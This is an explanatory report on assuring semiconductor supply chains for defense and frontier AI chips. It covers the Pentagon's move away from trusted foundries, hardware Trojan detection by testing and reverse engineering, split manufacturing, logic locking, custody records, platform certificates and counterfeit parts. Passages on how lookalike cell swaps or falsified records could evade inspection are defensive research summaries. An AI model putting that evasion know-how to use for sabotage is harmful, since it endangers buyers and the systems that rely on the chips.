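In May 2020 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernisation told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed, and that the department would use commercial foundries and presume that none of their chips was safe. The department called the new method "quantifiable assurance". The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) describes how it was supposed to work.

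Analysts first list the ways someone could attack a particular chip, how likely and serious each attack is, and how much each countermeasure would help. The office buying the chip then writes a plan explaining which countermeasures it will use and why it can accept the remaining risk. Finally, evaluators check that the analysis and the plan are complete and correct.

In a hypothetical case, analysts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone at the foundry inserts a hardware Trojan, and a test would catch nine out of ten Trojans. The chance of an undetected Trojan is then 1 in 10,000. The office can compare this with the risk from a stolen design or a counterfeit part and spend its money where it reduces the total risk most. Accreditation doesn't provide a risk estimate to compare, because a plant either has a certificate or doesn't.

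The best argument for the new method, however, is access to better chips. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that the Trusted Foundry programme has cut the military off from leading manufacturers and modern circuit designs. Developing an advanced chip can cost up to a billion dollars, which commercial firms recover by selling millions of units. Even if military offices pooled their orders and went from 10,000 chips to 100,000, that would still be too few. If the Pentagon wants advanced chips, it has to use factories that exist for other customers, and the companies that run them have little reason to adapt to its security rules.

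Older chips also put the military at a disadvantage in combat. Gleason says in *Intel Secure Enclave* that Intel's 18A process offers five times the power efficiency of the company's older Intel 16 process, or twice the performance. Gleason manages Intel's government foundry business and is selling 18A, but the general point that older chips are less efficient is sound. An aircraft or satellite has a fixed supply of power, so its radar can process less data with a less efficient chip, even if nobody has tampered with the chip.

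Supporters of accreditation have a strong reply when a design is classified. A commercial foundry needs the full layout to make a chip, and testing the finished chips cannot show whether someone there copied the file. Clearances and controlled access make a leak less likely. Chesebrough, an outreach contractor for the programme, calls accredited suppliers "the current standard for confidentiality". Quantifiable assurance was also meant to protect confidentiality, but a leak may leave no physical evidence to measure.

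The method also relies on probabilities that are hard to estimate. In the example above, if the true chance of a Trojan is 1 in 100, the remaining risk is ten times higher than the analysts thought, and careful work in the later steps won't correct the error. Attacks of this kind are rare or well hidden, so analysts have few cases from which to estimate how often they happen. The test's success rate also depends on which Trojans the testers thought to try. The method is more useful for comparing countermeasures than for showing that a chip is safe enough.

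The Pentagon also struggled to put it into practice. The department missed Congress's January 2021 deadline for setting security standards for buying chips. Officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and the difficulty of creating new procedures when the transition had begun only in July 2020. The NSA was supposed to analyse the threats, but in April 2021 it declined to help lead the work because it could not expand quickly enough. The DoD Inspector General found that the centre coordinating the department's laboratories had too little capacity for the requests it received, and that the official in charge of microelectronics lacked the authority to prioritise them.

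By April 2022 the research office seemed to contradict itself. Its deputy under secretary told the Inspector General that nobody could plan a transition until the method was shown to give enough protection, and that its effects on cost, schedule and performance still needed evaluation. He also complained that the Inspector General's report mischaracterised the trusted foundry model's effectiveness. The Inspector General replied that the report had not assessed effectiveness, and that the office had promised in its documents to replace "outdated security protocols based on 'Trusted Foundry'".

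An independent panel of 27 experts reviewed the dispute in 2023. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reports that the panel included the Trusted Foundry among its main strategies, describing it as a layer of protection for classified information on top of GlobalFoundries' commercial production. According to ExecutiveGov, the panel found that combining it with quantifiable assurance could reduce the risks of buying from commercial suppliers. Using both is sensible because accredited foundries can make classified designs that work at 12 nanometres, but not chips that have to be faster, which need some other form of assurance.

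### The rules in 2026

The Department of Defense still accredits suppliers but now also allows alternatives. Its Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), lets the department's services and agencies meet their microelectronics needs through accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or other risk-based methods that the head of the service or agency approves. For custom chips, they must still use an accredited supplier when one is available.

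Evidence-based assurance is a looser version of quantifiable assurance. The instruction defines it as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence "supported by data", but doesn't require anyone to calculate a probability. The evidence can include test results, a chip's security features, the handling of licensed circuit blocks, precautions against counterfeits and the use of an accredited supplier. Accreditation, which the research office once planned to phase out, is now one of several kinds of evidence.

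The instruction doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Blessing finds no public performance thresholds for trusted chips and says the department has often waived its requirements to save money or time. Such waivers may be reasonable in individual cases, but without a threshold an outsider can't distinguish a chip that passed a demanding review from one that received a waiver because it was late. The NSA's guidance on ASICs has the same order of preference as the department's rules. According to Rambus, which licenses chip designs, the guidance starts from the duty to use accredited processes unless a programme asks for a waiver, then explains how to manage the risks those processes don't cover.

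The largest attempt to restore access to advanced chips is the Secure Enclave, for which the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion in September 2024. According to Gleason, Intel is developing it with the Department of the Air Force as a protected layer within Intel's commercial factories, covering design, manufacture and packaging. The arrangement resembles GlobalFoundries' trusted production, but uses a far more advanced process. Intel has also finished a related programme, RAMP-C, in which defence companies designed and tested prototypes on 18A. Intel says these customers can now move to the Secure Enclave for volume production. Neither Gleason nor Intel's RAMP-C announcement mentions DMEA accreditation, so we can't assume that the Secure Enclave is accredited.

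The Pentagon had planned to provide most of the money for the Secure Enclave but pulled out, according to Fortune. Congress then required the funds to come from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. As a result, Intel's commercial grant shrank from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others*.

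The Secure Enclave also makes the military dependent on a single company, which caused trouble before with IBM and GlobalFoundries. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel's foundry business lost $2.1 billion, and only $293 million of its $5.8 billion in revenue came from outside customers. Intel plans to begin high-volume production on a newer process, 14A, in 2028. If it then retires 18A or stops making chips for others, the military will again need a new source of chips. Blessing argues that the Pentagon remains unprepared for such a decision by Intel, and recommends that military users agree on alternatives and transition plans in advance.

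### Can accredited suppliers provide frontier AI chips?

No accredited foundry makes the accelerators used for frontier AI. TSMC makes the B300's processor dies on a process several generations ahead of Malta's 12-nanometre one. An accredited broker could perhaps buy a finished B300 and document its custody from then on, but this would add no assurance about what happened in the factory. Intel's Secure Enclave doesn't yet provide an accredited source of these accelerators either. NVIDIA has an agreement with Intel for other kinds of processor, but Tom's Hardware reports that it includes no commitment to have Intel manufacture NVIDIA's chips.

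The Pentagon could not easily have built an alternative. A National Academies committee estimates that it would have had to start building an AI supercomputer around 2018 to keep pace with companies such as Microsoft. Its security rules would have limited any chips of its own for the machine to a 90-nanometre process, which the committee says was the finest that the Trusted Foundry programme supported at the time. The committee believes the department would have struggled to design a competitive chip even with unrestricted use of a modern factory.

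The military can still buy commercial accelerators as standard products. The accredited-supplier rule would apply if the Pentagon commissioned its own accelerator for a weapon. No accredited foundry could make a competitive one, so the head of the service or agency buying it would have to approve an unaccredited manufacturer and would need other evidence that the chip was safe to use.

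## Can a finished chip be tested for hidden changes?

A buyer who can't use an accredited factory can examine the chips instead. The buyer can run a chip and check its answers, compare its electrical behaviour with that of a chip known to be good, or take it apart and check the circuit against the design. Taking the chip apart exposes the circuit directly but normally destroys the chip, while the other two methods leave it usable.

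### Running and measuring the chip

In functional testing, a machine feeds the chip input patterns and compares the outputs with what the design should produce. This works well for finding manufacturing defects, because a broken wire usually makes many outputs wrong. But a hardware Trojan may do nothing until it receives a rare input, and no tester can try every input. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. SEMI's summary of the Qualcomm talk also warns that Trojans may get through standard testing.

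The test house also has to be honest. Rekhi and colleagues call the testing stage security-critical because a compromised tester could let unchecked chips onto the market.

Electrical measurements can reveal added circuitry even when it doesn't affect the chip's output during the test. Extra circuitry slightly changes the current a chip draws, the electromagnetic radiation it gives off and the time signals take to travel along its wires. Analysts measure a known-good chip, called a golden reference, and look for differences in the others. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) says that buyers in a global supply chain often have no such chip. Genuine chips also differ slightly from one another, which can mask a small change. If the foundry made the same change to every chip, the reference has it too, and the comparison won't reveal it.

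A laboratory could make its own reference by measuring a few chips and then taking them apart to confirm that they match the design. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends routine functional and electrical tests because they are cheap and don't damage the chip, but not as a substitute for physical inspection.

### Comparing the chip with its design

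*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how a full inspection works. Technicians usually dissolve the package with acid, then remove the chip's layers one by one through etching, polishing or ion beams. A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer in overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles, stacks the layers and identifies the wires and transistors, which analysts use to reconstruct the circuit. A mistake in removing one layer can ruin the next, so perfect results require several copies of the chip.

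In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues described a shorter method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Engineers build digital chips largely from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function such as a logical AND. The cells sit beneath the wiring, so the team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip and photographed the cells from below. Software then compared each cell in the images with the one listed at that position in the design file.

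The team, which worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate. Nobody could add a Trojan to existing chips, so a "red team" altered the design files instead. It made ten changes to each file, so that the real chip appeared to contain four extra cells and six replaced ones. A "blue team" then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

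| Chip | Cells | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, missing only three of the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris on the samples. These are good results, and a person could check 517 alarms by hand. But six replacements are too few to show whether the true detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nanometres is nearer 20% or 80%, and quantifiable assurance would need that rate for its calculations.

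The red team also placed its changes at random, whereas an attacker would choose where to put them. Because the method compares the chip with its design file, it can expose a change by a mask maker, a foundry or someone who intercepted the file on the way, but not a Trojan that the designer put in the file.

The size of AI chips is another obstacle to testing them. The team examined between one and two square millimetres of each chip, while each of the B300's two compute dies covers roughly 800. At the speed the team achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph one die. If false alarms occurred at the same rate, a design with a billion cells would produce about 245,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because a dedicated laboratory could do better. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* mentions microscopes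 made specially for photographing chips and says that working in a clean room would also help.

### Cells that look the same

The three misses at 28 nanometres could have come from poor images or from the cells themselves. To find out, Dorschel and colleagues combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell from the same pictures, which removed most of the noise. They then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Some cells with different functions had identical patterns, so a sharper image of the same kind wouldn't separate them. There was one such pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40 and five at 28.

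On the original test, the new method found all 24 replaced cells. It raised only 30 false alarms at 90 nanometres and 91 at 28, but more than 5,000 at 65, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. The perfect score partly reflects chance, because none of the red team's random replacements happened to use an identical pair. An attacker who knew the cell library could choose such a pair deliberately. Dorschel and colleagues showed that such replacements could defeat the access controls in a processor design, which they never manufactured.

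A designer can guard against lookalike swaps by telling the layout software not to use the confusable cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker at the foundry could still use those cells, but a replacement would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues expect more lookalikes in newer generations, although they studied only one 28-nanometre library and none at smaller sizes.

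Some changes, such as altering the impurities that control how silicon conducts, can affect a transistor's behaviour without changing its visible shape. Special microscope techniques can reveal some of these changes, but using them across a whole die would be costly and difficult. Dorschel and colleagues therefore consider only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. They write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against a foundry that could change anything.

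### Newer chips and better tools

Published research lags well behind the factories. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers on chip reverse engineering that stated which generation they studied, mostly between 180 and 28 nanometres. Only four covered FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors in the B300, and none covered the newer gate-all-around type that Intel uses in 18A. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that "current nodes cannot be properly verified". This could be too pessimistic, because their review excludes work mainly about Trojans and government laboratories may not publish what they can do. But the published results may also be less reliable than they look, since researchers had released 30 sets of tools and data and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results for only seven.

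X-rays could in principle show every layer of a chip without removing any. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the team had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that few buyers can use. The institute had earlier imaged a 16-nanometre FinFET chip without isolating a sample, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that high-resolution X-ray imaging is still too slow for large-scale inspection. Among tools that fit in a company's own laboratory, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) finds no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging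 finer than 500 nanometres.

AI has made more progress with reading the pictures. Software that traces wires in microscope images usually needs retuning for every new chip. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image-recognition model from Meta and tested it on 14 chips, the most advanced at 20 nanometres. They counted electrical mistakes, such as the software joining two separate wires. The error rate was 0.72% on the seven chips used in training and 5.53% on seven the model had never seen, compared with 22.25% for the best earlier method they could reproduce. An inspector looking for one altered connection among millions would still have many errors to sort through.

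Training images are scarce, partly because companies keep their chip layouts secret. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 artificial images from pictures of a smart-card chip. A model trained only on these outperformed one trained on 350 real images. All the real pictures came from that one type of chip, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do on other types. AI also doesn't remove the slowest part of the job, preparing and photographing the chip, which can take weeks to months according to Gehrmann and colleagues.

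### Several dies in one package

To check a B300, an inspector would have to examine the memory stacks and the interposer as well as the compute dies, and would need a design file for each kind of part. Memory makers have little reason to share their design files.

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) proposes using one trusted die to check the others in its package. All the dies share power wiring. The trusted die draws current in pulses at various frequencies, and its sensors record how the voltage responds. Extra circuitry elsewhere in the package changes that response even while inactive, so the method can in principle detect a dormant Trojan, which ordinary testing tends to miss. In experiments on a reprogrammable chip with several dies, it detected both a Trojan and tampering with the interposer. But it still needs a reference measurement from a good package, and someone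 has to establish that the checking die is sound.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues as concluding that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. The paper proposes designing equipment so that two parties who distrust each other don't need any processor that both trust.

### How many chips to open

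Suppose someone has altered 1% of a buyer's 10,000 chips. The buyer picks 300 at random for an inspection that destroys each chip but never misses an alteration. The chance that all 300 are sound is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the inspection has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. That chance falls to about 26% if only ten of the 10,000 chips are altered, and to 3% (300 in 10,000) if only one is. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip, the buyer would have to destroy 9,500 chips.

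Real inspections are less reliable. If inspectors overlook half the altered chips for random reasons, such as dust, the 95% falls to about 78%. But if the new cell looks exactly like the old one, they will overlook the change in every chip, and inspecting more chips won't help. Photographing 300 samples would also take one microscope 450 days, even if each were as small as the 28-nanometre one.

Testing a sample of chips is a reasonable defence against a distributor who mixes many recycled parts into a shipment, but a poor one against someone who tampers with a single unit meant for a particular customer.

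A change to the design file or the masks will appear in every chip made from them, so inspecting one chip can be enough if the inspection covers the whole chip, can reveal that kind of change, and uses a clean design file for comparison. If the foundry has several sets of masks, each set needs its own inspection. The buyer also has to know that the inspected chip came from the same production as the chips in use. Inspecting one unit still won't reveal whether someone swapped a die in another package or changed the firmware in another server.

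### When custodians cooperate

These checks assume that the people doing them aren't working with the attacker. The 0-to-10 severity scores from Rekhi and colleagues are one step in a wider analysis of what happens when custodians collude. The analysis starts with an attacker's aim and the stages where an attack could serve it, and ends with a decision about which stages are worth the cost of securing.

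Rekhi and colleagues reason that a larger conspiracy can insert more Trojans, so at least one is more likely to escape detection. If a test has a 90% chance of finding each Trojan and the results are independent, a single Trojan has a 10% chance of escaping, while the chance that at least one of three escapes is 27%. But the same test would find at least one of the three 99.9% of the time, and an investigator who finds one Trojan will probably look for others. The analysis leaves this out, so it may overstate how much conspirators gain by inserting more Trojans.

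A conspiracy that includes the tester is more worrying, because the tester might never report a hidden change. A buyer can guard against this by choosing a laboratory with no ties to the foundry and having a second laboratory test some of the chips.

### Keeping the foundry in the dark

Two preventive measures are meant to keep the foundry from understanding what it makes. A foundry that doesn't know what a circuit does will find it harder to steal the design or alter it for a particular purpose.

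In split manufacturing, as *TetrisLock* (2025) explains, an untrusted foundry with an advanced process makes the transistors and a trusted one adds the wiring, which usually needs less advanced equipment. The untrusted foundry never receives the full design. Researchers have made digital chips this way, according to *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025), although attackers may be able to get around simple versions. Stacked chips offer more places to divide the work than flat chips, where designers can hold back only the upper layers of wiring.

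*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes a proposal to divide the package, instead of the chip, between trusted and untrusted factories. A trusted domestic factory would use an older process to make an interposer with its own security circuits, and dies from untrusted makers could communicate only through it. This might suit the Pentagon's accredited foundries, which can't make advanced processors. The interposer could control what passes between dies but couldn't check what happens inside them. TSMC also packages the B300, so it would still handle a trusted interposer.

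Rekhi and colleagues' question about collusion also applies here, though they don't discuss split manufacturing and leave stacked chips for future work. The two factories could defeat the scheme by sharing their files. The untrusted foundry may not need an accomplice, because it could buy the product once it is on sale, strip it and read the wiring. It could then tamper with later batches, though not the first.

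Logic locking hides what the circuit does. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, and the chip works properly only once the key is loaded after manufacture. Without the key, the foundry can't sell working copies from an unauthorised production run.

Rekhi and colleagues' second example is logic locking, where the attacker aims to steal the design. Locking gives no protection against the designer or the company that loads the keys, because both already know the secret. A foundry is a strong adversary even alone, because it has handled many companies' designs and can compare the locked circuit with them. A user has a working chip, which the foundry lacks, and the chip's outputs give clues to the key. The threat score rises if the foundry and user cooperate, and it reaches 10 when the integrator and the tester join them. Recyclers are potential accomplices too, because a discarded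 chip is as useful to an attacker as one in service.

A foundry that makes a commercial accelerator can buy a working one, which gives it both kinds of knowledge without conspiring with anyone. Logic locking is therefore probably more useful for a military chip that never goes on sale than for a commercial accelerator such as the B300.

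## What do custody records prove as hardware changes hands?

A buyer can learn only from records whether the chip a laboratory opened came from the same production as the rest of a shipment. A chain of custody is a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. For a B300, it would have to start at the foundry and end at the data centre, and each company in between would write its own part.

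### From the wafer to the loading dock

Foundries process wafers in batches called lots, and they number each lot and wafer. A saw later cuts each wafer into dies that look identical, so the record needs another way to tell them apart. The industry standard SEMI E142 uses coordinates to record a die's position on its wafer and where the packager placed it, as Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*. A B300 contains two compute dies and eight memory stacks, so the record for one finished package should lead back to at least ten earlier records. The packager also gives the package a serial number and notes whether it passed its tests.

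When the package leaves for the board maker, the sender records the serial numbers, the carrier and the tracking number, and attaches the transport and customs papers. The recipient records what arrived and in what condition. A numbered seal on the crate helps show whether anyone opened it on the way, provided the recipient gets the seal number separately and checks it. The seal covers only that journey, so an intact seal doesn't show that the sender packed the right chips.

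These steps repeat for the board, the server and the rack. Once the parts are inside a working computer, the manufacturer can also store a signed list of the machine's components on it.

### A signed list of parts

A platform certificate is a list of the make, model and serial number of a server's main components. Software reads these details before the server leaves the factory. The manufacturer signs the list and ties it to a secret key in the server's security chip, so that nobody can pass it off as the list for another machine.

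NIST's cybersecurity centre built a demonstration with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Seagate and others. Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, describe how it worked, first on laptops and then on servers. They recommend that a buyer keep a new machine on an isolated network until it has passed the check. For a Dell server, the check has three steps:

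1. The buyer's software confirms that Dell signed the certificate and that nobody has altered it.
2. It challenges the server to prove that it holds the secret key that matches the certificate.
3. It scans the server's components and compares them with the list.

If either of the first two steps fails, the software stops before it compares any parts. If someone has swapped or removed a listed part, the software reports a mismatch and logs what was listed and what it detected.

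Owners also change machines for good reasons, such as adding memory, and checking the machine against its original certificate would then raise a false alarm. One remedy is a delta certificate, which lists only the changes and refers back to the original. The machine's owner usually issues it, and successive delta certificates form a history of authorised changes. For Dell servers, the company's technicians instead make a new list after a repair, and Dell signs it.

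In the team's tests, Intel's software rejected a parts list for a different computer and, separately, the wrong certificate. The team also changed the hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, to imitate a swapped component, and the monitoring system detected the change. When someone removed the cover of an HP laptop, the laptop locked and stayed locked until an administrator released it.

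These results show that the tools can detect a plain mismatch. They are weaker evidence that the tools would detect a substitution by a determined attacker. Boyens and colleagues state that their evaluation was not a "red-team exercise", in which specialists try to defeat a system, and none of the tests they describe used a substitute part that reported the original's serial number. Seagate's hard drives offered some protection against this because each drive could sign a fresh challenge with its own key. The evaluation team expected newer standards to bring similar checks to other components.

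The demonstration included no AI accelerators. A certificate for a B300 server could list each GPU's serial number, but the scan would not reveal whether someone had replaced a die inside the package before the server maker received the GPU.

### Linking records without a shared database

The records of a B300's earlier history are spread across the databases of TSMC, the memory makers, the board maker and others. These companies have little reason to share them with one another, let alone with every buyer. NIST has designed a way to link the records while each company or industry keeps its own. Pease, Wallace and colleagues described the mechanism in a 2025 draft, *Supply Chain Traceability*, and published the final version, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, in September 2026.

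The draft defines five kinds of record: make, assemble, ship, receive and employ (putting a product into use). Each record identifies the item and the organisation responsible, and gives the time of the event and the time it was recorded. It also links to earlier records. Each link gives the address of the database that holds the earlier record, the details needed to retrieve that record, and a hash of its full contents.

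Suppose an operator wants to trace a B300 in a server it has just received. The operator's record links to the integrator's shipping record. The operator's software retrieves that record, computes its hash and compares it with the hash in the link. If the two match, the software follows the next link, and so on through the board maker to the packager. There the chain branches, with separate paths to the compute dies and the memory stacks. The link can contain a code that unlocks one record, so the operator doesn't need an account with TSMC, and TSMC can keep the rest of its files private.

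If TSMC later altered its record of making a die, the hash stored in the next record would no longer match. A harmless formatting change would also break the match, so companies have to reproduce each record exactly. Someone also has to keep the databases running if the chain is to survive mergers, acquisitions and closures, as a NIST presentation says it does.

The draft has two gaps that matter for chips. It assumes that every item has a unique, reliably attached identifier, which is harder to achieve for a bare die than for a server. It also leaves to future research how to record one item being split into many. Its example is cutting a wafer into chips, which is one of the first events a B300's record would have to cover.

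The links also run only backwards, so they help a buyer trace a chip's origin more than they help a government find out where it went. A smuggler has no reason to record that a server has arrived in a forbidden place, so the chain would end with the last company that kept honest records. An exporter could still investigate when a shipping record has no matching receipt.

### An accurate record of a bad chip

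A custody record shows which company claims to have held an item, and when. If others have stored the record's hash, they can check that nobody has changed the record since. The record can't show that the claim was true, or that the item was sound when the first company recorded it.

If someone at the designer adds a Trojan to the B300's layout, TSMC will manufacture it with the rest of the chip. TSMC can then accurately record making the die, the packager can accurately record packaging it, and every hash will match. The hashes will also match if a company enters a false record, because a hash only shows whether a record has changed since it was hashed. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that tracing depends on the integrity of the companies that contribute records.

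Records are more useful once there is other evidence. If a laboratory finds a Trojan in one chip, lot and mask records can help identify which other chips probably have it, and shipping records can help find them. Signed records also make lying riskier, because a company that signs a false one leaves evidence against itself.

### How doubt accumulates

Small risks at each transfer add up. Suppose a B300 changes hands seven times between the foundry and the operator, and assume for illustration that each transfer has a 99% chance of being sound, meaning that the right item arrives unaltered and is recorded as such. If the transfers are independent, the chance that all seven are sound is 0.99⁷, or about 93%. In a purchase of 10,000 chips, roughly 680 would have at least one bad transfer in their history.

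A B300 also has ten main pieces of silicon, each with a history before packaging. If each history also has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that everything is sound falls to 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if failures at different transfers are independent. That is doubtful when one company signs several records. TSMC makes some B300 dies in Arizona and packages them in Taiwan, so it would sign for making the die, shipping it, receiving it and packaging it. All four records are probably true if the company is honest and careful, but all four may be false if its managers have decided to hide something. A buyer with four matching records therefore has confirmation from only one company.

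If each of the seven transfers has a 99% chance of being sound, dependence between them can't push the chance that all seven are sound below 93%, because seven 1% risks add up to at most 7%. The bigger problem is that the 99% may depend on sender and recipient checking each other.

For example, suppose the sender makes an error, by accident or on purpose, in 10% of transfers, and the recipient catches and corrects nine out of ten of these errors. Only 1% of transfers then contain an uncorrected error, so each transfer has a 99% chance of being sound. If the sender and recipient in one transfer collude, the recipient corrects nothing, and that transfer has only a 90% chance of being sound. The chance that the whole chain is sound drops from 93% to about 85%, although the paperwork looks the same.

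When one company is at both ends of a transfer, the receiving staff may catch mistakes, but they would be a weak check on a decision made by the company's management. Staff at TSMC's plant in Taiwan, for example, could well notice that the company's Arizona plant had sent the wrong box. When Dell repairs a server, it employs the technician, makes the new list of parts and signs it, so the new certificate gives the owner no independent evidence that the repair was honest. The owner can at least compare the old and new lists to see which parts changed.

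A second signature is evidence that a record is accurate only if the second signer checks it. In Intel's system, the computer maker compiles and uploads data about each machine, and Intel signs it. The signature protects the data from later changes, but Intel isn't in the factory to see whether the data describes the machine correctly.

### Rejects and used chips sold as new

Publicly documented hardware Trojans are rare, but buyers report hundreds of suspect parts every year. Many of these are probably ordinary chips with a false history. Surplus, rejected and recycled chips can reach buyers through the grey market, meaning sales outside the manufacturer's authorised channels. According to I-Connect007, US defence purchasing rules count a part as counterfeit if it is used but sold as new, or if it has a false lot number or date code.

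Nitza Basoco, a manager at the test-equipment maker Teradyne, described a typical case to Semiconductor Engineering. Customers returned faulty devices to a company where Basoco used to work. The company found that the devices had failed testing somewhere in the supply chain, and that someone had then picked them up and sold them. The chips were genuine, so checking who made them would not have exposed the problem. A record of the failed test could have, if the customers had been able to look it up.

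The best regular figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect electronic parts. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* for ERAI gives a total of 1,055 suspect counterfeit and substandard parts reported in 2024, the most since 2015. It calls this a 25% rise, but ERAI had earlier reported 786 parts for 2023, which would make the rise 34%. ERAI may have revised its earlier count. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* shows that the number of reported parts fell by 29.1% in 2025, even though worldwide chip sales rose by 25.57%.

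That fall is hard to interpret. Reports used to rise and fall with chip sales, so the change may mean that fewer counterfeits are in circulation, but buyers may also be catching or reporting fewer of them. Sales figures can also rise because chips cost more, even if no more are sold. ERAI's totals cover all kinds of electronic parts and depend on someone noticing a problem, so they can't show what share of AI accelerators are recycled or fake.

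Estimates of the cost of counterfeits are weaker still. Semiconductor Engineering quotes annual losses of $7 billion to $10 billion, but its source is an industry paper from 2018 or earlier. Daniel DiMase, who runs the consultancy Aerocyonics, told the magazine that the real cost is about ten times higher once delays, retesting and security risks are included, but he didn't show how he reached that figure.

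Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI's Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025) found that parts still available from authorised sellers are not significantly less likely to be suspect than old parts that manufacturers no longer sell. Shortages increase the risk. Smith, in *2024 Numbers Crunch*, describes purchasing staff who turn to unfamiliar online sellers when they face long waits and pressure from customers. Buyers of AI chips face the same pressure when the memory makers have sold out and TSMC's production lines are full.

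Recycled chips are also hard to catch with a system like NIST's. A used B300 has a genuine serial number and manufacturing record. Its first operator may have recorded putting it into use, but each record links only to earlier ones. A dishonest reseller could attach a new shipping record to the manufacturing record and leave out the years in between. A buyer who followed the links back would find no sign that the chip had been used. To expose the fraud, someone would have to search for every record that mentions the serial number. The 2025 draft suggests adding records for returns, refurbishment and disposal in the future, but these would help only if the companies that handle old equipment filled them in.

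### Who keeps these records, and who pays

Large chip designers have traced their products for years, mainly to improve quality and find the causes of defects. Their systems are usually custom-built and cover only part of the supply chain. Semiconductor Engineering calls the adoption of digital certificates for chips "spotty, at best". Because their profit margins are thin, packaging companies have been reluctant to adopt even SEMI E142, which requires little more than coordinates. Huntley, whose company sells software for meeting the standard, says that some packagers now lose business because they haven't adopted it. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but customer pressure could plausibly change packagers' minds.

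Platform certificates are easier to adopt because one manufacturer can introduce them without waiting for the rest of the supply chain. Dell offers them across its PowerEdge servers, and the network-equipment maker ZPE Systems publishes instructions for checking its certificates in *How to Validate the Platform Certificate* (2024).

NIST's linked records are at an earlier stage. The final version of the framework came out in September 2026, but software to demonstrate it was still under review, according to NCCoE's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, an announcement from NIST's cybersecurity centre. The centre says existing tracing systems are often fragmented and limited to one industry. The pharmaceutical industry is further ahead, and the NIST presentation names its MediLedger system as a working example of a chain of linked records.

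Large data-centre operators would benefit most from tracing AI chips, and they can afford it. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA says they want to pay for traceable chips because of silent data corruption, in which a faulty processor produces wrong results without warning. An operator that finds one such chip wants to know which others came from the same batch. This is a commercial reason to keep good records even if nobody attempts sabotage.

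The cost to operators is unclear. Mike Borza of the EDA company Synopsys says the necessary features add cost and complexity to a chip and its manufacture, and chip makers will pass the cost on to their customers. Neither he nor the other specialists in the article give a price per chip. Boyens and colleagues include figures only in an invented example about a company that has bought counterfeit servers. Demanding more information about where parts came from raises the company's costs by 20% and reduces the harm by 20%, while changing supplier raises costs by 40% and reduces the harm by 80%. Changing supplier is better value in that example, but a B300 buyer could change distributors or server makers much more easily than it could avoid TSMC.

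## How can delivered hardware prove its identity and state?

A custody record is only as reliable as the companies that wrote it, but once a server arrives, its owner can also get evidence from the machine. In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it has loaded, and software on another system checks the statement before anyone relies on the device. Attestation adds to the platform certificate, which covers the parts a server contained when it left the factory, by also covering firmware that a distributor or repair shop could have changed since then.

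Altered firmware could falsely report that nothing has changed, so attestation starts from a small part of the device that later firmware can't modify.

### From a fused key to a signed reply

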